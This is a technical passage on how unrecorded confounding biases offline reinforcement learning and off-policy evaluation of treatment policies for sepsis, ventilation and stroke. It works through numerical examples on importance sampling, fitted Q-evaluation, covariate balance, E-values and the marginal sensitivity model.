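where π_b is the behaviour policy. Doctors treated half of all patients in the state, so a treated severe patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a treated mild patient 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted death rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 50 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 30%, which is correct. However, the records reveal only the 0.5. An analyst who does not know the 0.8 and 0.2 can't calculate the weights, though assuming a limit on how far they can lie from 0.5 gives a range for the true death rate.

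### Why more data does not help

With the 1,000 patients in the table, a standard 95% confidence interval for the drug's apparent harm would be 8 to 20 extra deaths per 100 patients. With 100,000 patients, it would narrow to 13.4 to 14.6. The drug actually prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients, so more data makes the analyst more certain of the wrong answer. A larger network only fits the observed death rates of 42% and 28% more closely.

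No other algorithm could do better from these records alone, because a different hospital could have produced the same ones. Suppose that in a second hospital all patients in the state are equally ill, doctors give the drug to a random half, and it raises the death rate from 28% to 42%. The two hospitals' records would look the same, but doctors should give the drug in the first and withhold it in the second.

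Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, proved a version of this for sequences of decisions. They constructed two processes that generate identical data but in which the same new policy has different values. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each of T decisions, the values differ by 2εT, where ε is how far the hidden factor moves the probability of treatment from one half. Even if the hidden factor moves that probability only to 45% or 55%, the values differ by a tenth of the largest possible return. Any estimate from the data must be wrong by at least half that gap for one of the processes.

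### How the error reaches earlier decisions

The Q-learning target from the previous section, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is a form of Bellman update, which calculates the value of one decision from the estimated value of the next. Confounding in the estimate for one decision therefore also biases the estimates for earlier decisions, even if those decisions were not confounded themselves.

Suppose that four hours earlier, doctors had to choose between options A and B. Option A brings every patient to the state in the example. Option B brings them to another state, where 29% die and the value is 71 − 29 = 42. No unrecorded factor influences this choice. With γ = 0.99, the update gives A a value of 0.99 × 44 = 43.6 and B 0.99 × 42 = 41.6, so the policy chooses A. It then withholds the drug, and 40% of patients die, compared with 29% under B. Even if patients were given the drug, 30% would die under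 A.

The maximum in the target adds to the problem by selecting the treatment that looks best because of confounding. It also selects random overestimates, but these shrink as data accumulates, whereas the bias from confounding does not.

When hidden factors influence every decision, the errors add up. Kausik and colleagues showed that with unlimited data, the worst-case error of fitted Q-evaluation grows in proportion to εT² when ε is small. At each of the T steps, the estimate of the patient's next state can be off by an amount proportional to ε, and each error can affect the rewards from all remaining steps. Doubling the number of decisions can therefore quadruple the error, while the largest possible return only doubles. In practice, errors in opposite directions may partly cancel.

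### Factors that change and factors that last

That result assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step and depends only on the current recorded state. Researchers call such confounders memoryless, and Kausik and colleagues give the medical example of an accident during treatment. Frailty is not memoryless, because a patient who is frail at ten o'clock is still frail at noon.

Bruns-Smith argues that hidden factors in medicine almost always persist over time, and gives a patient's socio-economic status as an example. Van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues (2022) identified overall fitness, which is close to frailty, as a hidden confounder in lung cancer research in *Individual treatment effect estimation in the presence of unobserved confounding using proxies*.

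A hidden factor that lasts over time creates a second problem. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) distinguishes biased estimation from partial observability, where the recorded state leaves out something that helps predict the patient's future. If the hidden factor is drawn afresh each time, it biases estimation, but the recorded states still satisfy the Markov assumption, under which the current state and treatment contain everything in the record that is relevant to what happens next. If the factor lasts, estimation is biased and the Markov assumption also fails.

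Suppose severity in the example lasts and doctors make a new choice every four hours, treating 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones each time. Each recorded treatment then multiplies by four the odds that the patient is severe. After three treated windows the odds are 64 to 1, and after three untreated windows they are 1 to 64. Two patients can therefore have identical measurements at noon but very different risks. Their earlier treatments indicate which patient is probably severe, but a policy based only on the noon state cannot use that information.

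The same accumulation can produce a large bias in evaluation. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe a treatment that has no effect. Half of the patients will do well whether or not they are treated, and doctors are slightly more likely to treat them. If doctors treat 59% of the patients who will do well and 41% of the others, then 59% of treated patients do well after one decision. After 18 decisions, or three days of four-hour windows, 99.8% of the patients treated every time do well. Even with unlimited data, importance sampling would estimate a 99.8% success rate for always treating, when the true rate is 50%.

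A lasting factor can cause errors even when doctors' choices don't depend on it. Suppose half of patients cannot tolerate a drug, nobody knows which half, and a trial assigns the drug at random in each of two windows. In the first window, intolerant patients who receive the drug move to a worse recorded state, and everyone else stays in the original state. Of those who stay, a third are intolerant patients who did not receive the drug. Fitted Q-evaluation would use that mixture to predict the second step of a policy that always treats, even though no intolerant patients would remain in the original state under that policy. Kausik and colleagues proved that errors of this type can grow almost as large as the return itself.

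Adding the previous treatment to the state solves the problem in this trial, which is one reason to use the history encoders described above. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) makes a similar suggestion for hidden factors that depend only on the last few steps. Frailty usually predates the hospital stay, so a few more windows may provide only partial information about it. There are no earlier windows to use at the first decision.

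Most methods for confounded data nevertheless assume memoryless confounders, but "memoryless" has more than one meaning. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also applies the term to fixed baseline factors, such as psychosocial circumstances in HIV care, and excludes only factors that earlier treatment can change. Whether a method covers frailty therefore depends on which definition it uses.

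### Where hidden reasons come from

Many unrecorded reasons for treatment arise at the bedside. Namkoong and colleagues note that clinicians use what they see and what patients tell them, but little of this becomes coded data. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so their other illnesses may be missing too. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the first antibiotics by making sepsis harder to recognize, and it also worsens the patient's chances.

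Other facts are in the hospital's files only as free text. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician and compared its recommendations with patients' notes. One patient's measurements were mostly normal, and the policy recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours plus a vasopressor. According to her notes, she was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, had shown signs of fluid on the lungs, and was receiving drugs to remove fluid. A second patient died, although all five courses simulated under the learned policy ended in survival. According to the notes, this patient had stage IIIA lung cancer. Such facts can influence both treatment and survival, but the model's numerical inputs did not include them.

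Decisions to limit treatment usually bias estimates in the opposite direction from hidden severity. With the same death rates as in the example, suppose the higher-risk half have chosen limited care, so doctors treat 20% of them and 80% of the others. Recorded death rates would then be 18% with treatment and 52% without. The drug would appear to prevent 34 deaths per 100 patients, when it really prevents 10. Sepsis data probably contain both patterns, so analysts cannot assume even the direction of the overall bias.

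Shortages of beds and staff can also be confounders. When a unit is full, staff may start a vasopressor late and also check on the patient less often. A hospital could work out how busy its unit was from its admissions log, but researchers using MIMIC cannot, because its anonymisation shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount.

### Copying the withdrawal of care

When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors may lower or stop vasopressors while lactate keeps rising, which can be the right decision for that patient. But if the model's inputs omit the move to comfort care, the data only pair rising lactate with falling doses. A policy that learns this pattern could recommend less support for a deteriorating patient who wants full treatment.

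Ren and Liao (2026) call this toxic mimicry in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. Their audit found a decision transformer that lowered vasopressor doses as lactate rose.

Methods that keep a policy close to normal practice are especially vulnerable to unrecorded reasons for treatment. Suppose doctors stopped vasopressors for 80% of the patients in one state and continued them for 20%. Continuing is 0.25 times as common as stopping, so batch-constrained learning with a threshold of 0.3 would exclude it, whatever its estimated value. Ordinary Q-learning errs in the opposite direction, because deaths among patients taken off the drug lower the estimated value of stopping and make continuing look more beneficial than it is.

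Researchers can reduce both errors by excluding patients on comfort care, if they can identify those patients. The AI Clinician's exclusion rule requires vasopressors to have stopped by the end of the data, so it does not exclude dying patients whose doctors were still lowering the dose.

### Finding confounders in clinical notes

Researchers can sometimes use clinicians' notes to recover part of what the clinicians knew. In *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records*, Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues (2022) tried this with 1,822 patients with prostate cancer and more than 700 with early lung cancer at Stanford. They counted common terms in each patient's notes, then fitted one model to predict treatment and another to predict survival. They treated terms that helped predict both as potential confounders and added them to the usual variables, such as age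 and tumour grade.

They then compared their estimates with randomised trials, using the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in two groups (1 means no difference). For prostate surgery against active monitoring, the usual variables gave a ratio of 2.71, which would mean surgery greatly increased deaths. Adding the terms from the notes reduced it to 1.10, close to the trial's 0.93, although the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 2.21.

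Two terms, "bladder" and "urothelial", accounted for much of the change. Some patients had surgery for bladder cancer, and pathologists then found a prostate tumour in the tissue. These patients counted as surgical cases and died more often, largely for reasons unrelated to prostate surgery. Oncologists could recognise this explanation because the method produced words, which they could check against the notes.

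The method worked less well for other comparisons. For lung cancer, the ratio for surgery against radiation moved only from 0.39 to 0.54, although clinical judgement and a small pooled trial analysis suggested that the treatments were about equal. Estimates for radiation against monitoring in prostate cancer also moved only slightly. Word counts also lose context, so "resident" could mean a trainee doctor or someone living in a nursing home.

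Later work applies the same approach on a larger scale. *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment* cites growing evidence that adding many automatically selected variables often controls confounding better than using only the ones that researchers choose.

Sepsis would be harder than the cancer comparisons, which each involved one main treatment choice, because a sepsis policy makes a new decision every few hours. Each decision can use only notes written before it. A discharge summary may state the diagnosis that explains an early treatment, but it also states how the patient fared, so using it as an input would give the model information from after the decision. Earlier notes may also lack the reason for a treatment, because a doctor treating a patient in shock may not write it down until hours later.

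## Estimating a policy's value from records, and testing for hidden confounding

Hospitals need to know how patients would fare under a learned policy before they let it influence treatment. Developers usually use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's value from records of patients whom clinicians treated without following it. The main methods use the records differently, but all assume sequential ignorability. If clinicians acted on something the record omits, the confounding that biased the policy's training also biases its evaluation.

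### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose care resembled the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues give the basic estimate for N patients as

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the return of patient i. The weight wᵢ is a product over all of that patient's decisions:

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π is the new policy and π_b the behaviour policy.

In the earlier example, 1,000 patients share a recorded state, but half are severely ill and half mildly ill. Clinicians gave the drug to 500 of them, so π_b is 0.5 for either choice. To evaluate a policy of never treating, the analyst gives treated patients a weight of 0 and untreated patients a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Of the untreated patients, 140 died, so the estimated death rate is 140 × 2 / 1,000, or 28%. The death rate under current care is 35%, so never treating appears to prevent seven deaths per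 100 patients. In fact, 40% would die if no one were treated. Weights that accounted for severity would give that figure, but the analyst can't calculate them without seeing severity.

Long stays cause a separate problem, even when the record is complete. Most learned policies recommend a single treatment in each state, so a patient whose care differed from the policy even once gets a weight of 0. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended treatment 80% of the time in each four-hour window. Over 18 windows, only 1.8% of patients match throughout, and each gets a weight of about 56. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment half the time, only one patient in 262,144 matches.

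Weighted importance sampling makes the estimate more stable by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of recorded returns, but it has some bias in small samples. If only one patient has a weight above 0, the estimate is that patient's return.

The effective sample size shows how serious the problem is:

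ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

With equal weights, the effective sample size equals the number of patients. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, it is about 4. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites 10% of the patients as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. Effective sample sizes in sepsis studies are far below that minimum. The policies Sun and Tang compared had effective sample sizes between 1% and 2% of the test set.

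Gottesman and colleagues found even fewer usable patients. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of 25 had received exactly what the learned policy recommended. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the evaluation gave little information about long illnesses. They also tried a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, which is as close to normal practice as a policy of this type can get. It matched the treatment of 167 patients, whose stays averaged six windows.

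One variant weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in problems such as glucose control, where every step can have its own reward, but not when the only reward is survival at the end. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that spread their recommendations over several treatments, because more patients then have nonzero weight. A doctor would choose among the recommended treatments.

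### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation

Fitted Q-evaluation uses a model of outcomes in place of weights. It fits a Q-function for one fixed policy π by repeatedly training it to match the target

r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′).

This is the Q-learning target with the policy's choice in place of the maximum. The policy's estimated value is the average of Σₐ π(a | s₀) Q(s₀, a) over patients' first recorded states s₀.

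Fitted Q-evaluation learns from every patient, including those whose care differed from the policy, and it does not multiply a long series of weights. It still has to extrapolate when the policy recommends treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and its network must be flexible enough to represent the true Q-function. Errors from either problem can build up over a long stay because each target includes the network's own estimate for the next window. An error at the last of 18 decisions can pass back through the other 17. Errors from grouping records into time windows also carry over into the estimate, as in the simulated diabetes trial described earlier, where fitted Q-evaluation made policies look much better than they were.

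Some studies skip this step and report the Q-values that the policy learned in training. These tend to be too high because they are computed with a maximum over actions. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that they were 5 to 131 times higher than the results of fitted Q-evaluation. Both are estimates, since nobody knows the true values, but a gap that large makes the Q-values from training unusable. Rhee also cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, while the correlation for Q-values from training was below 0.3.

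Doubly robust estimation combines a model with weights. For a single decision, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ [V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))],

where V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q̂(s, a) is the model's estimate for the policy. The second term corrects the model by the amount it was wrong about patients who received the recommended treatment. With enough data the estimate is right if either the model of outcomes or the model of clinicians' behaviour is right, which is where the name comes from.

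For a sequence of decisions, the same correction applies at each step, working back from the last:

V̂ₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ). The ratios multiply as the calculation moves back through the stay, so the large weights of importance sampling return. If a patient's first treatment differs from the policy's, ρ₀ is 0 and that patient contributes only the model's guess. With few matching patients, the result therefore depends mostly on the model.

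In the example, 28% of untreated patients die, and fitted Q-evaluation uses that rate as its estimate of mortality under a policy of never treating. The doubly robust estimate is also 28%, because untreated patients died at exactly the predicted rate and the correction is zero. Both of its models fit the records accurately but omit severity. All three methods therefore give the same figure, which is 12 percentage points too low. Their agreement is some evidence that the models fit well, but it doesn't show that unmeasured confounding is absent.

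### The AI Clinician's estimated benefit

The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling to support their claim that its policy would improve survival. They also used it to choose that policy from 500 candidates. Choosing the best of many noisy estimates favours policies whose estimates are too high by chance, but their second test, on patients from other hospitals, should remove that bias. That test would still be confounded if doctors in those hospitals also treated sicker patients more aggressively for reasons that the records omit.

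Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, examined how much such estimates can show. They used a similar design, split 19,275 patients into training and test sets 50 times, and evaluated the resulting policies in several ways. Returns had to lie between −100 and +100, but the unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude.

Estimates from a model of how patients move between states were more stable but far too optimistic. Given the discount factor and typical length of stay, a policy under which every patient survived would have a value of about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and also leave in about half the usual time.

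A weighted doubly robust estimate put the learned policy above the clinicians. However, that estimate uses the same kind of model, so it has the same optimistic bias. When the researchers used weighted importance sampling without a model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored best. Only patients who never received either treatment count towards that policy's score, and they were less ill than the rest. In principle, weights correct for recorded differences in illness by counting the sickest untreated patients many times, but they can't do this when the data contain almost no such patients.

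The recommendations also varied with the random starting point. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process from different starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% with 200 groups. These policies can't all be the best one, and an evaluation based on a few dozen patients is unlikely to distinguish between them.

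Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), giving more detail about their methods and maintaining that the system had shown how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations. According to Rhee, Luo and colleagues also questioned in a 2024 audit whether reported gains in this field reflect real benefits of treatment. A high estimate is weak evidence for the AI Clinician's policy, since the same method can give its highest score to withholding treatment, though this does not show that the policy is worse than ordinary care.

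### Comparing patients whose care matched the advice

Researchers often add a simpler test, concordance analysis, which compares outcomes between patients whose care matched the model's advice and those whose care did not. Doctors find the result easy to understand. But nobody assigned patients to the two groups, so the groups can differ in the same ways as treated and untreated patients, even though the test seems to avoid the statistical problems of off-policy evaluation.

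In the example, the learned policy withholds the drug. Patients whose care matched the policy had a death rate of 28%, one third lower than the 42% rate among the others, even though following the policy would increase deaths.

Raghu and colleagues, among others, used a version of this test that plots mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. The plots are often U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the two doses agree. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for two obviously bad policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. These also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the curves for all three policies looked the same.

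The way studies group doses explains much of this. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every group except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless the policy recommends the highest group, the difference between the two doses nearly equals the dose the patient received. The curve then mostly shows that patients who received large doses were sicker and died more often.

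VentPilot, a system for mechanical ventilation, shows how large these differences can be. Lee and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. It learns ventilator settings from patient records and accounts for intensive care doctors' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose own group develops such methods, reports in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) that the team built the system with data from 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

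Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers weighted patients to adjust for recorded differences between them. Bihorac notes that agreement may still be more common among patients who were easier to treat, and that a doctor may have chosen a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly. An algorithm trained on routine care is likely to recommend the routine settings that a steadily recovering patient needs, but doctors may have to try unusual settings when a patient's lungs are failing. The patient's condition would then cause both the disagreement with VentPilot and the extra days on the ventilator.

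Fitted Q-evaluation also estimated a higher value, in units of the study's reward, for VentPilot than for the clinicians. This is a separate result, but it comes from similar records and would share any bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation.

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (2023) reports a similar pattern for patients waking from general anaesthesia. Outcomes were worse when clinicians' ventilator settings were further from the model's. The researchers suggest that the model's settings may be better, but the same pattern could appear if patients who were difficult to ventilate had both worse outcomes and settings further from the model's.

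### Covariate balance

Statisticians have developed checks for comparisons like these, and one of the most common is covariate balance. If an analyst has weighted patients correctly, those who received different treatments should look alike on average in age, blood pressure and every other recorded variable, or covariate. For a single choice between treating (A = 1) and not treating (A = 0), the condition is

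E[1(A = 1)S / e(S) − 1(A = 0)S / (1 − e(S))] = 0,

where S is a covariate or a list of them, 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and e(S) is the propensity score, the probability of treatment given S. The check doesn't use outcomes, so analysts can carry it out before they know which result it would favour.

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis task, with four-hour windows and 25 dose combinations. None of the earlier sepsis studies they examined with continuous patient states had built a propensity model, so they trained their own. For every pair of treatment sequences up to a given window, they compared the weighted average of each covariate:

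|μ̂₁ − μ̂₂| / √(σ̂₁²/n + σ̂₂²/n).

The numerator is the difference between the two weighted averages. The denominator measures how much that difference would vary by chance, where σ̂₁² and σ̂₂² are the variances of the weighted values and n is the number of patients.

Researchers commonly accept values below 0.25, and the sepsis data did not meet that standard. This is weak evidence of imbalance, because the usual threshold comes from a version of the metric that divides by the spread of the covariate, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A difference divided by its own standard error averages about 0.8 even when the groups are perfectly balanced, so most balanced data would also fail. Spear and colleagues recognise that the threshold may not transfer, and they also checked whether weighting improved balance.

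By that test, weighting helped only early in the stay. The table shows how many windows had better balance for the median covariate in the test data after weighting. The researchers repeated the analysis with fluid doses alone, and with stays cut to a maximum length.

| Maximum windows per patient | Fluid and vasopressors (25 actions) | Fluid only (5 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
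| 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 13 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 |

Fewer actions clearly helped, and shorter stays occasionally did. With 25 actions, there are 625 possible treatment sequences after two windows and nearly 10 million after five, so most sequences soon have at most one patient.

Spear and colleagues show that two common ways of stabilising the weights only appeared to solve the problem. One method caps the largest weights. After enough windows every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally and the metric returns the same result as it would without weighting. The other divides by the average weight, as weighted importance sampling does, so the weight cancels out when a sequence has only one patient. The basic metric was misleading for a different reason. The differences between the weighted averages grew over time, but the metric's denominator grew faster, so the metric fell and appeared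 to improve.

Spear and colleagues give two possible explanations for their results. The treatment model may be wrong or may omit differences between patients, in which case existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias. Alternatively, the check may be too noisy to be informative about long sequences of decisions.

Their results give some support to both explanations. The best model for all 25 actions predicted treatment only moderately well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.48 on test data, compared with 0.66 for fluid alone. But when the researchers cut the training data to the size of the test set, balance lasted for as few windows as in the test set. This suggests small samples account for at least part of the failure. Under either explanation, the check gives no reassurance about decisions after the first eight to sixteen hours.

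The paper also claims that covariate balance can detect a hidden confounder, but this does not hold for a variable that nobody recorded. The paper removes one variable from the propensity model and shows that the weights then fail to balance the full set of covariates, which still includes the removed variable. An analyst with real data can check balance only for recorded variables, and a correct model of treatment given those variables will balance all of them, even if an unrecorded variable also influenced the doctors.

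In the severe and mild example, every patient has the same recorded state, so a weight of 2 for everyone balances the record perfectly. After weighting, 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group are still severely ill. A balance check on severity would expose this, but severity was not recorded. With enough data, a fully flexible propensity model would balance the record and pass the check whether or not a confounder was missing. Spear and colleagues suggest instead that balance under such a model would test only for hidden confounding, but they list this idea among those they did not investigate.

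The check can still help find a poorly fitted propensity model. It can also reveal a confounder that the hospital recorded but the model omitted. For example, researchers could leave terms from clinical notes out of the model and then test whether the weights balance them.

### E-values

Since the record can't reveal a missing confounder, analysts can instead ask how strong one would have to be to explain their result. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, answers this for a risk ratio, RR, which is the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in another. For a ratio above 1,

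E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A hidden factor could fully explain the association if, after adjustment for recorded variables, it were associated with both the treatment and the outcome, each by a risk ratio of this size. A weaker association with one can be enough if the association with the other is stronger.

In the example, 42% of treated and 28% of untreated patients died, a risk ratio of 1.5. The E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. Hidden severity's associations with treatment and with death both exceed that. Severe illness was four times as common among treated patients (80% against 20%), and it multiplied the risk of death by three without the drug and by five with it. A doctor who knew that severity had effects of this size would not trust the drug's apparent harm. The E-value is only a threshold for judging those effects, so the doctor has to learn their size from another source.

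E-values are less suited to treatment policies, which involve many decisions. A policy's estimated benefit is also a difference in average return, which has no standard conversion to a risk ratio. The next section covers methods that assume a limit on hidden confounding at each decision and calculate how far the policy's value could change.

### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

Rhee applied several of these checks to one policy, using a Korean registry of stroke patients from 20 large hospitals. The policy chose drugs to prevent further clots, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. Its six options were different combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, including none of the three. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after a 2018 change in Korean guidelines.

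The reward depended mainly on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided the score by 6 and reversed its sign, so that higher values were better. One point on the scale, which Rhee takes as the smallest difference that matters to patients, therefore corresponds to 0.167 in the reward.

Rhee first used an earlier, larger set of the registry's patients to compare five families of algorithm: conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained learning, implicit Q-learning, a decision transformer and simple imitation of clinicians. Rhee found no evidence that any of them improved on the clinicians. The later tests, on the 44,894 patients, used only conservative Q-learning and varied the reward.

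With a standard reward, fitted Q-evaluation estimated the policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the clinicians', a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for deterioration in the first three days raised the difference to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A researcher who stopped there could have reported a highly statistically significant improvement, even though it is only 6% of the smallest difference that matters.

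Importance sampling could not confirm the result. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was close to 10¹⁵. Each patient had only two decisions, so a short horizon doesn't guarantee usable weights. The weights were unusable mainly because the policy often recommended anticoagulants alone for patients with an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation), while clinicians prescribed that option for only 2.5% of all patients. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, eight times the advantage it was meant to check.

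Rhee suspected that the policy was getting credit for how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 baseline features, without treatment data. The model explained 70% of the variation in scores. Rhee then rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted scores, and adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way.

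| Reward | Estimated advantage over clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| With penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Same penalty, prognosis removed from final score only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

In an analysis of one-year outcomes in 35,744 patients, the advantage likewise fell from 0.0133 before adjustment to −0.0004 after it. Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding, because the reward reflects prognosis as well as any effect of treatment.

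The experiment shows convincingly that the apparent gain was fragile, because changing the reward could make the same algorithm look significantly better or significantly worse than clinicians. The explanation is less certain. A patient's baseline prognosis does not depend on the treatment. If the state contained all of that prognosis and fitted Q-evaluation were exact, subtracting it from the reward would lower both policies' values equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. A change in the difference therefore suggests estimation error, or information among the 743 features that was missing from the 421 used as the state. By Rhee's definitions, the adjusted reward also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of prognosis.

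Rhee describes the adjustment as a stress test, not a causal remedy. It uses only recorded features, so it cannot remove confounding from anything doctors saw but did not record. It may also remove some real benefit, because the prediction can absorb part of a treatment's effect when treatment depends on baseline condition. Rhee estimates this loss at no more than 27%, which would not be enough to explain the drop.

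The study also calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which would suggest that only an extremely strong confounder could explain the gain. Rhee concludes that E-values miss confounding that enters through the reward. But the study calculated this E-value in an unusual way, by dividing the estimated gain by its standard error and treating the exponential of the result as a risk ratio. An estimate about 2.2 standard errors from zero becomes a risk ratio of about 9, however small the gain is for patients. Under other assumptions about the standard error, the same gain had an E-value of 36 or 302. This E-value mostly reflects statistical precision, so its failure here is not good evidence against ordinary E-values.

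It was also hard for a learned policy to show a benefit in this registry. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the recorded features stayed practically the same, so there was almost no sequence to learn from. Care already followed guidelines closely, and more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation received anticoagulants. Sepsis patients' conditions change from hour to hour and their doctors disagree more about treatment, which leaves more room for improvement but also means that unrecorded reasons can influence more decisions.

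## Learning policies under an assumed limit on confounding

Sensitivity analysis replaces sequential ignorability with a weaker assumption. The analyst accepts that hidden information influenced treatment, sets a limit on how strongly, and calculates every policy value consistent with the records and that limit. Unlike an E-value, which is calculated from a finished result, the methods below set the limit first and then search for a policy that does well in the worst case it allows.

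### The marginal sensitivity model

Most of these methods use the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It compares two probabilities of treatment under the behaviour policy: π_b(a | s), which depends only on the recorded state, and π_b(a | s, u), which also depends on the hidden factor u. The comparison uses odds, the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment:

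1/Γ ≤ [π_b(a | s, u) / (1 − π_b(a | s, u))] / [π_b(a | s) / (1 − π_b(a | s))] ≤ Γ.

The analyst assumes that hidden information changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ, the sensitivity parameter. With Γ = 1, hidden information has no influence on treatment and sequential ignorability holds. An infinite Γ places no limit on that influence.

Importance sampling needs the weight 1/π_b(a | s, u) for each patient, but the records provide only w = 1/π_b(a | s). Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, show that under the model the correct weight lies between

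1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1).

In the earlier example, doctors treated half of the patients in one recorded state, so w is 2. With Γ = 4, the correct weights lie between 1.25 and 5, which correspond to treatment probabilities of 80% and 20%. Doctors treated severe and mild patients at these rates, so 4 is the smallest Γ that covers the confounding in the example.

The weights must also average 2, because the 500 treated patients represent all 1,000. Without this requirement, an analyst could give a weight of 5 to every treated patient who died and get a death rate of 0.42 × 5/2, or 105%. With it, at most a fifth of the treated patients can have a weight of 5, and the rest must then have a weight of 1.25. If that fifth all died, the death rate from treating everyone is (0.2 × 5 + 0.22 × 1.25)/2, or 63.75%. If they all survived, it is 26.25%. The table gives the same calculation for other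 values of Γ, ignoring sampling error.

| Γ | Range of weights | Deaths if all are treated | Deaths if none are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 42% | 28% |
| 1.2 | 1.83 to 2.2 | 38.5% to 46.2% | 25.7% to 30.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 35% to 51.7% | 23.3% to 35% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 31.5% to 56.5% | 21% to 42% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 26.25% to 63.75% | 17.5% to 55% |
| No limit | 1 or more | 21% to 71% | 14% to 64% |

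The two ranges first touch at Γ = 1.5, where both include 35%. Below that value, the analyst would wrongly conclude that withholding the drug saves lives. Above it, the analyst cannot tell from the records which option is better.

The true death rates, 30% with the drug and 40% without it, are well inside the ranges for Γ = 4. The ranges are wide because the model limits how strongly the hidden factor affects treatment but not how strongly it affects survival. The worst case therefore includes a hidden factor that perfectly predicts who will die, but severity is a much weaker predictor.

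### Choosing a policy by its worst case

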